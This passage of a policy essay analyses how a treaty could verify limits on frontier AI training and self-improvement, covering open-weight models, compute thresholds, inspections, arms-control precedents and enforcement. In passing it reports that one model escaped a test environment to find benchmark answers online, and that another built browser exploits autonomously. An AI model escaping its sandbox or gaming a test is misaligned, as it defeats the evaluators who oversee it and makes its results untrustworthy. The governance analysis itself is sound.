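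Some of these measures would restrict ordinary academic life. Scher includes proposals for high-risk researchers to register their plans with the authorities and submit results for review before publication. Precedents include ethics boards for research on people and American laws that keep nuclear weapon designs and some patent applications secret. But computer scientists often share their code openly, and Scher warns that governments could use the controls to suppress legitimate research or damage it by implementing them poorly. It is also hard to predict which ideas will matter.

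Governments could apply the rules only to organisations and individuals with the expertise and resources to advance the frontier, and automate the review to keep delays to permitted work short. This would spare most academics, but some important work would escape notice because many discoveries need little compute. Governments could accept that gap and rely more on reviewing large training runs. Universities could then keep publishing, although a covert project could also use their results.

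Companies object that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. Anthropic addresses a similar concern by giving evaluators sensitive information in confidence and having them publish their conclusions. Its arrangement with METR shows that a company will do this voluntarily with an evaluator it trusts, but it would not trust a rival state's inspectors in the same way. Automated code review could reduce what inspectors see, but both sides would have to trust the software, and a laboratory could still worry that a detailed finding would reveal its method.

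The hardest objection to answer is that inspections could require intrusive surveillance. Scher's list of measures includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secure workplaces without personal phones, sting operations and lie detectors. He acknowledges that, without adequate safeguards, governments could use such powers for political repression. Automated systems could limit human review to material they flag as a possible violation, but somebody would still decide what they search for. Whistleblower channels are much less intrusive, and Scher sees little risk of their misuse.

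The case for lie detectors is the weakest, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Suppose a test catches 80% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of innocent people. Screening 20,000 researchers, ten of them violators, would flag about eight violators and 1,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred investigations of flagged researchers would concern a violator, though Scher thinks even a weak signal could justify further investigation.

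## Open-weight models and countries outside an agreement

Inspecting every declared laboratory would still miss models that people have already downloaded and countries that never agreed to inspections. Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that nobody can recall open models after people download them. The copies would still work if the developer deleted the original files. The developer also loses much of its ability to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

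### What an agreement can still control

Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using weights that are already public, so their draft agreement limits large modifications to them. A treaty could also cover future releases, the companies that host models for paying customers, and the publication of new training methods.

The best open models are easier to control because they are so large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 TB when compressed to four bits, according to a report on the Chinese technology site IT Home (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). The largest cluster that the draft exempts from monitoring has 1.28 TB of chip memory, so even the compressed model does not quite fit. Most users will have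 to rent access from companies with bigger machines, and inspectors could visit those companies.

This protection is unlikely to last. A compressed trillion-parameter model already fits, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer chips match the frontier within a year or less.

### How far open models trail

For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight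 model, came out on December 1 with 323 points, 175 days after a closed model had reached that level. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The French company Mistral also released a large open-weight model, Large 4, in late October.

Other tests give different gaps. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the leading open model further behind in hacking. An undated comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. Kimi K3.1 Pro's rank also depends on the test. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that at launch it was second only to Claude Opus 5.5 on another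 Artificial Analysis index. But it came thirteenth in a ranking described by 问舟 and based on more than 17,500 sessions of real work. Closed developers may also have reached all these levels earlier with private models.

None of these measures isolates the ability to do AI research. If open models trail by three to ten months in that ability too, a downloadable model would match OpenAI's October 2026 agents between January and August 2027. This projection is rough, but it gives negotiators an idea of how soon the abilities they want to limit could become publicly available.

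A model that trails the leading models by a few months can still be dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Without human input, it built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. It did not manage the same with Chrome, and it was not trying to copy itself. But it succeeded against software that more than 200 million people use, whereas Palisade's earlier replication experiment used servers with deliberate flaws.

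### Testing before release

Governments could forbid developers to publish a model's weights until independent evaluators have tested it. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service from October 23 and published the weights 12 days later. A treaty could lengthen this interval and make publication depend on the test results. While the developer hosts the only copies, it can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Constantin reports that the previous version, Kimi K3, escaped a test environment in August to find a benchmark's answers online, which makes the precaution reasonable.

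Evaluators cannot establish the most a model can do, and a mistaken decision to approve the release of its weights could not be reversed. A wide safety margin would reduce the risk but also keep harmless models from the public. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention.

### Removing an ability

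Developers could also try to remove research ability before release. Nobody has shown that this works, but Moonshot tried something similar with hacking. It removed hacking-related material from the training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding skills. It then compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
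|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro still gained 47.7 percentage points over K3, compared with 57.2 without the cuts, so the cuts cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot wanted only to avoid pushing the frontier of hacking ability with an open release, and K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models.

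Research ability would probably be harder to remove. AI research is largely programming, mathematics and interpreting results, so a developer could hardly remove the skill and keep a useful coding model. Scher considers filtering the training data, training a model to refuse, and "unlearning" (training it to lose particular knowledge). All three have serious robustness problems, though he thinks they may still add some value.

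Users can also train a downloaded model further. K3.1 Pro shows how much this can add. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. Moonshot also replaced some of K3's internal layers, so post-training may not explain the whole gain. A small group could not afford an upgrade on that scale, but restoring one missing skill might cost far less.

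One developer's restraint achieves little if others do not follow, because anyone who wanted more hacking ability than Kimi K3.1 Pro offers could download DeepSeek's model instead. Governments could impose the same rule on all developers through export controls. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that find software vulnerabilities. Scher also cites the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of states coordinates export controls. The group added "intrusion software" to its control list in 2013. Governments could add models capable of AI research to the list, but they would first have to agree on how to measure that ability.

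### Allowing only approved models

Inspectors could also require monitored chips to run only models on an approved list. Scher prefers this to a list of banned models because it is very hard to prove that a model cannot do research. The rule would not remove anyone's copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it could stop hosting companies from running the model, and few users have enough memory to run it themselves.

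Current chips and software make it hard to prove which model is running. The nearest precedent, digital rights management, uses cryptographic checks to stop people from copying films or software, and it has a poor record. Each time customers post-train a model, they also produce new weights, so inspectors would have to approve each version or trust the host to report what had changed. The rule would not apply to exempt or hidden clusters, where smaller open models run well.

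Weights that a company keeps private can still be stolen. Scher doubts that companies' security would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Training methods are even harder to protect, because the secret may be small enough for an employee to remember. Limits on publication would delay the spread of methods but could not ensure that nobody outside the company had them.

### How a fixed threshold weakens

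Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today could then be matched with 10^22 FLOP in about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3). At that point, a developer could produce an equally capable model with a training run small enough to need no approval under the draft.

The drafters take the threefold rate from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers models up to 2023. The underlying estimate, which Tadepalli quotes, is that the compute required halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the hundredfold fall could take anywhere from 2.5 to 7.9 years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also gives a rate of about threefold, but bases it on the falling cost of running open models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's Dario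 Amodei.

Some newer estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and tracks the least compute used so far to reach each level of capability. The median fall in this amount was 16-fold a year, and the subjectively weighted average was 60-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and warns that the data are poor.

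| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Time from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, for large models | 2.2-fold | 5.7 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 years |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

Threefold a year is near the low end of current estimates, so a treaty that relied on it might work for only half as long as its drafters expected. In the draft, the technical body's director can lower the limits immediately when delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. Lower limits would also soon affect ordinary computers. At threefold a year, the exemption for 16 H100s would have to shrink to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues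 doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

### What a ban would do to the rate

All these estimates come from years in which companies were rapidly adding chips, staff and money. A ban would end that growth, and progress in methods would probably slow with it. Training budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this growth may have driven the measured gains in efficiency more than the passage of time did. If so, freezing compute would also keep the threshold effective for longer.

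Much of the progress may also come from better data, including distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities using 3% of the training compute. After a freeze there would be no stronger models to learn from, but people could keep distilling the existing ones. A ban might therefore do more to stop new capabilities than to stop people from reaching today's capabilities with less compute.

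Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress is proportional to effort, the threshold would last 42 years instead of 4.2 at 10% effort. But researchers might drop their weakest ideas first, so progress could fall less than effort does. If progress follows the square root of effort, the threshold would last about 13 years at 10% effort and 42 at 1%. Under the same square root assumption, Epoch AI's tenfold rate gives only about six years at 10% effort.

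Automation could make Scher's guess too low, because the threat of prison would not deter AI agents on a hidden cluster, and a few people could direct many of them. If open models become good at research, the number of researchers who have stopped work will be a less reliable measure of how fast progress continues.

### What a US–China agreement would cover

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. An agreement between the two countries would cover roughly four-fifths of that capacity. Moonshot and Amazon would have to follow it, but Mistral and others using the remaining fifth outside American or Chinese jurisdiction would not. These shares are based on where the chips are located, and the companies using them may be based elsewhere.

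In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days behind the leading closed models, so the six-month estimate now looks too long. The estimate of a couple of years depends on whether developers in other countries can still get chips.

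The drafters would deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stay out, and would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They expect the two powers to bring in nearly everyone else. Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its status is disputed. The drafters point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. It could accept AI inspections in a similar way.

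The same treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues think a single success outside an AI agreement could be catastrophic, so their agreement would have to stop outsiders more reliably than one of the most widely accepted arms treaties has. Their design also gives smaller states a reason to be suspicious, because only the United States and China would sit on its first governing council, and each could veto decisions.

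### A coalition without the two powers

A coalition without the United States and China could not limit most of the world's compute. It could still bind its own developers, such as Mistral, and set conditions for hosting models on its territory. Several signatories of the Paris Call have some of this leverage, including France, where Mistral is based, and the Netherlands, where the lithography company ASML is based.

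Stopping ASML's sales would slow new chip factories but would not affect the chips that American and Chinese companies already have. The two governments could also retaliate, and few smaller states would risk that for a rule that left the leading laboratories free to continue. More realistically, a coalition could first develop tests and inspection methods on its own companies. The United States and China could adopt these procedures if they later decided to negotiate. Until then, the coalition's rules would restrain some of the developers who are behind but none of the largest.

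### University research across borders

University researchers write papers with colleagues abroad, share code publicly and use chips in other countries. A treaty would have to specify whether its limits apply to the researcher, the university or the chips. The draft binds each party within its own borders and jurisdiction. A team in a country outside the agreement could therefore lawfully publish a method that universities inside it may not develop, and anyone could read the paper.

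Member states could at least keep a new method from abroad out of their large data centres until it was approved, because the draft allows training runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list. This restriction would not apply to smaller runs. The draft's definition of frontier methods also excludes techniques that do not change a model's weights, such as prompting. Much university work on agents could probably continue, including work on scaffolds that make existing models more capable.

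Open publication can also help inspectors. Scher notes that the IAEA systematically collects and analyses scientific papers as part of its nuclear checks. An AI inspectorate could do the same to learn how quickly methods are improving and decide when to lower its thresholds. If governments kept too much research secret, inspectors would lose one of their few ways to track progress in countries they cannot enter.

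### Whether slow violators matter

People who think small violators can be ignored argue mainly that important discoveries have needed a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review and some small tests by a University of Chicago team. The team found that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply scale them up from smaller versions. Using a new method in a frontier model would also require a large cluster, which inspectors could monitor.

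The opposing argument is that a small group can build on papers from countries outside the agreement, better chips, and methods that other small groups have found, rather than making the whole advance itself. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size, or an approach to AI that needed far fewer chips than today's, could make a threshold obsolete with little warning.

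Much of this disagreement depends on how long the limits must last. For a pause of two or three years, the evidence suggests that small groups would remain far from training a new frontier model if large clusters really are under control. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, and in that time even a tenth of the present research effort could make the original thresholds useless. A red line on self-improvement is harder to enforce than a limit on frontier training, because a group can break it by improving a downloaded model that is well behind the frontier. Each strong open-weight release before the agreement takes effect would give such a group a better starting point.

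## How much certainty is enough, and what follows a violation

Some small violations would escape every check available to governments. Before signing an agreement, a government therefore has to decide whether it could tolerate the violations it would miss. American and Soviet negotiators faced the same question over missiles and warheads.

Woolf (2011) told the US Congress in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* that no arms treaty is "100% verifiable". The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was the first to allow extensive inspections on American and Soviet territory. Yet the United States learned only in 1990 that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23s, a Soviet missile that the treaty was meant to eliminate, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009). Nuclear inspectors also expect to miss some violations. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons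 Proliferation* (2025) gives the IAEA's modelling target as a chance of about 90% of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material.

### The standard of adequate verification

During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to offset the threat. The Reagan administration wanted "effective verification", which also required detecting smaller breaches that called for a political response. Woolf finds that the two standards were much alike in practice. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes Reagan's negotiator Paul Nitze, who defined effective verification as detecting any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side the benefit of it.

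Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, argued that under this standard any cheating small enough to stay hidden would not affect the military balance, and anything larger would come to light in time. *The politics of verification*, a 1980s study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that the argument depended on both sides having very large arsenals. One proposal for a ban on producing bomb material would have accepted a monitoring system that could miss secret production of up to 1% of the American stockpile each year, enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown doubted that any president could defend such a figure in public.

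### How much cheating matters, and how quickly

Brown's argument still works fairly well for the training of new frontier models, because that takes thousands of chips running for months. It is much weaker for small-scale self-improvement. A group with 16 H100s would be very hard to find, and people disagree about whether anything it could achieve would matter. Other countries might tolerate the risk if the group could only make a downloaded model somewhat better, but they could not if it might discover a method that a government then used in a large data centre.

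Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, argued in 1961 that inspection must increase as arsenals shrink, because ten hidden warheads matter far more against 50 than against 5,000. By the same reasoning, a freeze on AI would need stricter checks than a deal like Plan A. But SIPRI points out that demands for verification grew after 1961 even though arsenals were growing, because the two sides became more suspicious of each other. If Washington and Beijing distrust each other enough, a technical finding that small clusters are harmless may not reassure either of them.

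Estimates of the time available to respond vary just as widely. A hidden cluster of 16 chips would exceed the draft agreement's post-training limit in about six months. A government that expelled the inspectors from a declared site with 100,000 H100s would need nine or ten months, at 40% utilization, to perform the 10^27 FLOP that one speculative estimate gives for training Mythos Preview. Scher and colleagues concede that keeping the chips makes this "breakout time" short. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

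Self-improvement could shorten these times. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), Gordon Goldstein predicts that AI able to rewrite its own code will cut the time between innovations from months to "literally seconds". No inspectorate could respond that fast. But he gives no evidence for the figure, and experiments still take time to run on chips. METR tentatively estimated a doubling of the pace for Anthropic, which would halve the time to respond.

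Early detection is also less useful when nobody can undo the result. A state can destroy illegal missiles while inspectors watch, and it can confiscate a computing cluster, but it cannot take back a training method that has spread or weights that someone has copied elsewhere.

### Four precedents

| Agreement | What the parties checked | What failed | Closest match in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT agreements (1972, 1979) | Missiles, launchers and bombers, mainly by satellite | The parties disagreed about what the evidence meant | Large data centres |
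| Nuclear safeguards | Declared nuclear material and sites | Iraq ran an undeclared programme | Declared chips, with others hidden |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared chemical stocks and plants | No country has used its right to a challenge inspection | Suspicious laboratories and clusters |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing, because the treaty set up no inspections | The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme | Small-scale research and post-training |

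Satellites were suited to verifying SALT because missile silos and submarines are large. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of verification. The term covered satellites, radar and electronic surveillance, though SIPRI notes that the treaties never defined it. The 1979 treaty also banned coding missile-test data in ways that would impede verification, but the country conducting the test decided which data that covered. Critics such as the Heritage Foundation, in *The Verification Issue*, accused Moscow of militarily significant violations, including a new missile, the SS-25. Some American officials thought the alleged violations made no difference to the balance of power.

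*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that checking large-scale AI projects, which use thousands of specialised chips, could become no harder than the work nuclear inspectors have handled successfully. States would first have to develop affordable ways of checking chips without exposing secrets. They would also need to set up an incomplete system in advance, so that they could close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

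Iraq shows the danger of checking only what a country declares. The IAEA was inspecting Iraq's declared material while the government pursued a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency's members responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets inspectors in countries that accept it receive more information, visit more places and take environmental samples that can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work. A forbidden AI experiment leaves no such traces on the chip that ran it, so AI inspectors would depend more on records and informants. Intelligence agencies would help here, as they have with undeclared nuclear sites, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

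The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspection right of the four. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which is not allowed to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever done so. One likely reason is that the demand is a public accusation, and the accuser looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. The draft superintelligence agreement could make such inspections even less likely. Its Executive Council would have to approve them, and the United States and China would each have a veto there, so they could apparently block inspections of their own sites.

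Small-scale AI work most resembles the research that the Biological Weapons Convention covers. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, describes the line between permitted and prohibited biological work as murky, because the treaty allows defensive research. AI has the same problem, since a university and a violator could run nearly identical experiments on identical chips. Biological and small-scale AI work can both fit in an ordinary building and need few people. Russia acknowledged the Soviet biological programme, which was far larger than a 16-chip AI project would be, only in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect. AI inspectors have one advantage because they can count new chips at a few factories, whereas anyone with a sample can grow more bacteria.

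### Two illustrations of detection

Nobody has measured how often inspectors would catch a hidden AI project, so the numbers in both of these examples are invented.

Suppose three independent channels could expose a project. Each month, the chance of exposure is 2% through electricity records, 3% through intelligence and 5% through whistleblowers. The probability that the project stays hidden for a month is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 90.3%, and the probability that it stays hidden for a year is 0.903^12, or about 29%. Three weak channels together therefore have about a 71% chance of exposing it within a year.

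That may be enough to deter a company with a lot to lose. SIPRI mentions the view that even a 30% chance of detection would deter a violator, though others demanded 90%. But the chance of having caught the project is only 46% after six months, when a 16-chip cluster would reach the post-training limit. And if ten projects each face a 71% chance of detection within a year, there is a 97% chance that at least one goes undetected all year. That would hardly matter if the treaty could tolerate a few small violations, but it would be a serious failure if the treaty could not tolerate any.

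The channels must also be independent. The yearly figure would fall from 71% to 46% if any precaution that defeated the best channel, such as moving the work to another country, also defeated the other two. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of checks as "largely independent", but a person working alone on a few chips could escape several of them at once.

False alarms cause a different problem. Suppose inspectors screen 10,000 small clusters, ten of which are breaking the rules, using a test that catches 90% of the violating clusters and wrongly flags 5% of the compliant ones.

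| | Clusters | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violators | 10 | 9 |
| Innocent owners | 9,990 | About 500 |
| Total | 10,000 | About 510 |

Fewer than one alarm in 50 is real. If a team needed a week to investigate each alarm, ten teams would be busy for a year. Inspectors could apply a second, independent test of the same accuracy to the flagged clusters, which would leave about eight violators and 25 innocent owners. That list is manageable, but the two tests together would miss two of the ten violators. Some innocent owners would probably fail both tests for the same reason, such as unusual but lawful research.

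Even large sites have many lookalikes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with individual mines drawing up to 500 MW. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also use electricity around the clock.

### From an alarm to a finding

A sensible procedure would give the accused several chances to explain before anyone imposed a penalty:

1. Clarification: the inspectorate or a suspicious government asks for an explanation and the relevant records. The 1972 SALT agreements set up a Standing Consultative Commission for such questions, and its proceedings were secret.
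2. Inspection: if the answer is unsatisfactory, inspectors visit the site, examine the chips and logs, and interview staff.
3. Finding: the parties decide whether the evidence shows a breach and how serious it is.
4. Response: the violator stops and corrects the breach, or other states impose penalties.

Woolf describes the third step as political rather than technical, because the evidence is rarely complete and the treaty may not clearly cover what happened. Precise definitions help. The 2002 Moscow Treaty between the United States and Russia had no agreed definition of the warheads it limited, so neither side could check the other's count. The 1991 START I treaty had 124 definitions, according to Ifft's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*. Negotiators have yet to agree on even the main definition for self-improvement, and people with the experience to do that work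 may become scarce. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, warns that stalled arms talks could erode negotiators' skills.

The accused may also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could presume a violation in that case, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The draft superintelligence agreement goes further by presuming that a developer who exceeded the limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence, so the accuser would not have to prove intent.

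It is less clear who would find a great power in violation. Roberts describes the UN Security Council as the last resort under the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties. The United States and China can each veto its decisions, and either could also block the draft agreement's Executive Council. Each would probably judge the other's compliance itself, as Washington and Moscow did. A private violator is easier to deal with, because its own government can seize the chips and prosecute. Other countries would then only need to check that the government had done so.

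Wrong accusations can do lasting damage. In the early 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. Roberts writes that many friendly governments were unconvinced and stopped trusting American evidence. SIPRI thought that even proof that yellow rain had a natural cause would not repair all the harm to relations. Evidence of an AI violation could be harder to present, since it might be code from a secret source that experts interpret differently.

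Suspicion also affects how people read the evidence. SIPRI describes an experiment in which student supervisors could watch one worker closely but not the other. Both workers produced the same amount, yet most supervisors trusted the closely watched worker less than the other one, apparently because they suspected that he or she worked only under observation. By the same logic, years of clean inspections might convince a hostile government only that the other side complies while inspectors are present.

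A government that is certain of its evidence may act without waiting for a procedure. In 2007 Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria, and the IAEA investigated only afterwards. A mistaken attack on a data centre that was training a medical model could start a conflict. Requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, as Baker and colleagues propose, would reduce that risk but also slow the response to a real violation.

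### Making a violation costly

Detection deters only if the violator expects to lose more than it gains, as Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*. He distinguished measures that only restore the military position that would have existed without a treaty from measures that leave the violator worse off. Roberts quotes Ikle's summary of how a cheat would see the first kind, "heads you lose, tails we're even", since cheating carries little risk if the victim only restores the old position.

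With AI, the injured country could most obviously restore the balance by resuming its own development, but that would restart the race the agreement was meant to stop. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Their draft relies first on diplomacy and sanctions, then, if necessary, on other ways of disrupting the project. Cutting off a violator's chip supply would hurt a country that depended on imports, but it would come too late to stop a small project that already had its chips.

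The historical record of enforcement is discouraging. Ifft calls the response to violations "probably the weakest aspect" of verification regimes. Writing in 2001, Roberts found few cases in which a serious violator had returned to compliance without regime change. He also observed that states rarely act against cheating that does not threaten them directly. East Asian governments had shown little interest in Iraq's weapons, and Middle Eastern governments had shown little interest in North Korea's. If self-improving AI endangers everyone, all governments have a reason to enforce the limit, but those that doubt the danger will be reluctant to pay for sanctions over a violation involving a few dozen chips.

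### A rule that nobody can check

Some people argue that a rule is worth having even without verification. The George W. Bush administration proposed a ban, with no verification provisions, on producing material for nuclear weapons. According to New Paradigms Forum, the proposal's defenders thought it was more honest than a treaty that falsely promised effective checks, and that it would establish a norm without giving anyone a false sense of security.

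A ban on AI self-improvement could change behaviour even without verification. Employees would be more likely to report work that is clearly forbidden. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort by at least 90%, mainly because people and investors would obey the law, though this assumes credible enforcement.

Opponents reply that an unverified rule restrains only those who choose to obey it. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union went on to build a secret programme despite a treaty that both had signed. The Moscow Treaty also had no verification provisions of its own, but Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld argued that it needed none because both sides already planned to make the reductions. AI developers, by contrast, have an incentive to continue the work that a red line would restrict. OpenAI openly aims to automate AI research, and a country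 that stopped such work could fall behind one that continued in secret.

The reply applies most strongly to states and large companies, which could gain a decisive lead by cheating and have the chips to exploit it. It applies less to the thousands of small groups that inspectors cannot monitor, since most of them have no strong reason to break the law. An unverified rule would probably stop much of their work, but not the work of the most determined groups. A treaty could therefore leave small clusters to each country's own police and courts while international inspectors checked the large ones. It should state this division openly, so that no government relies for its security on compliance it cannot check.
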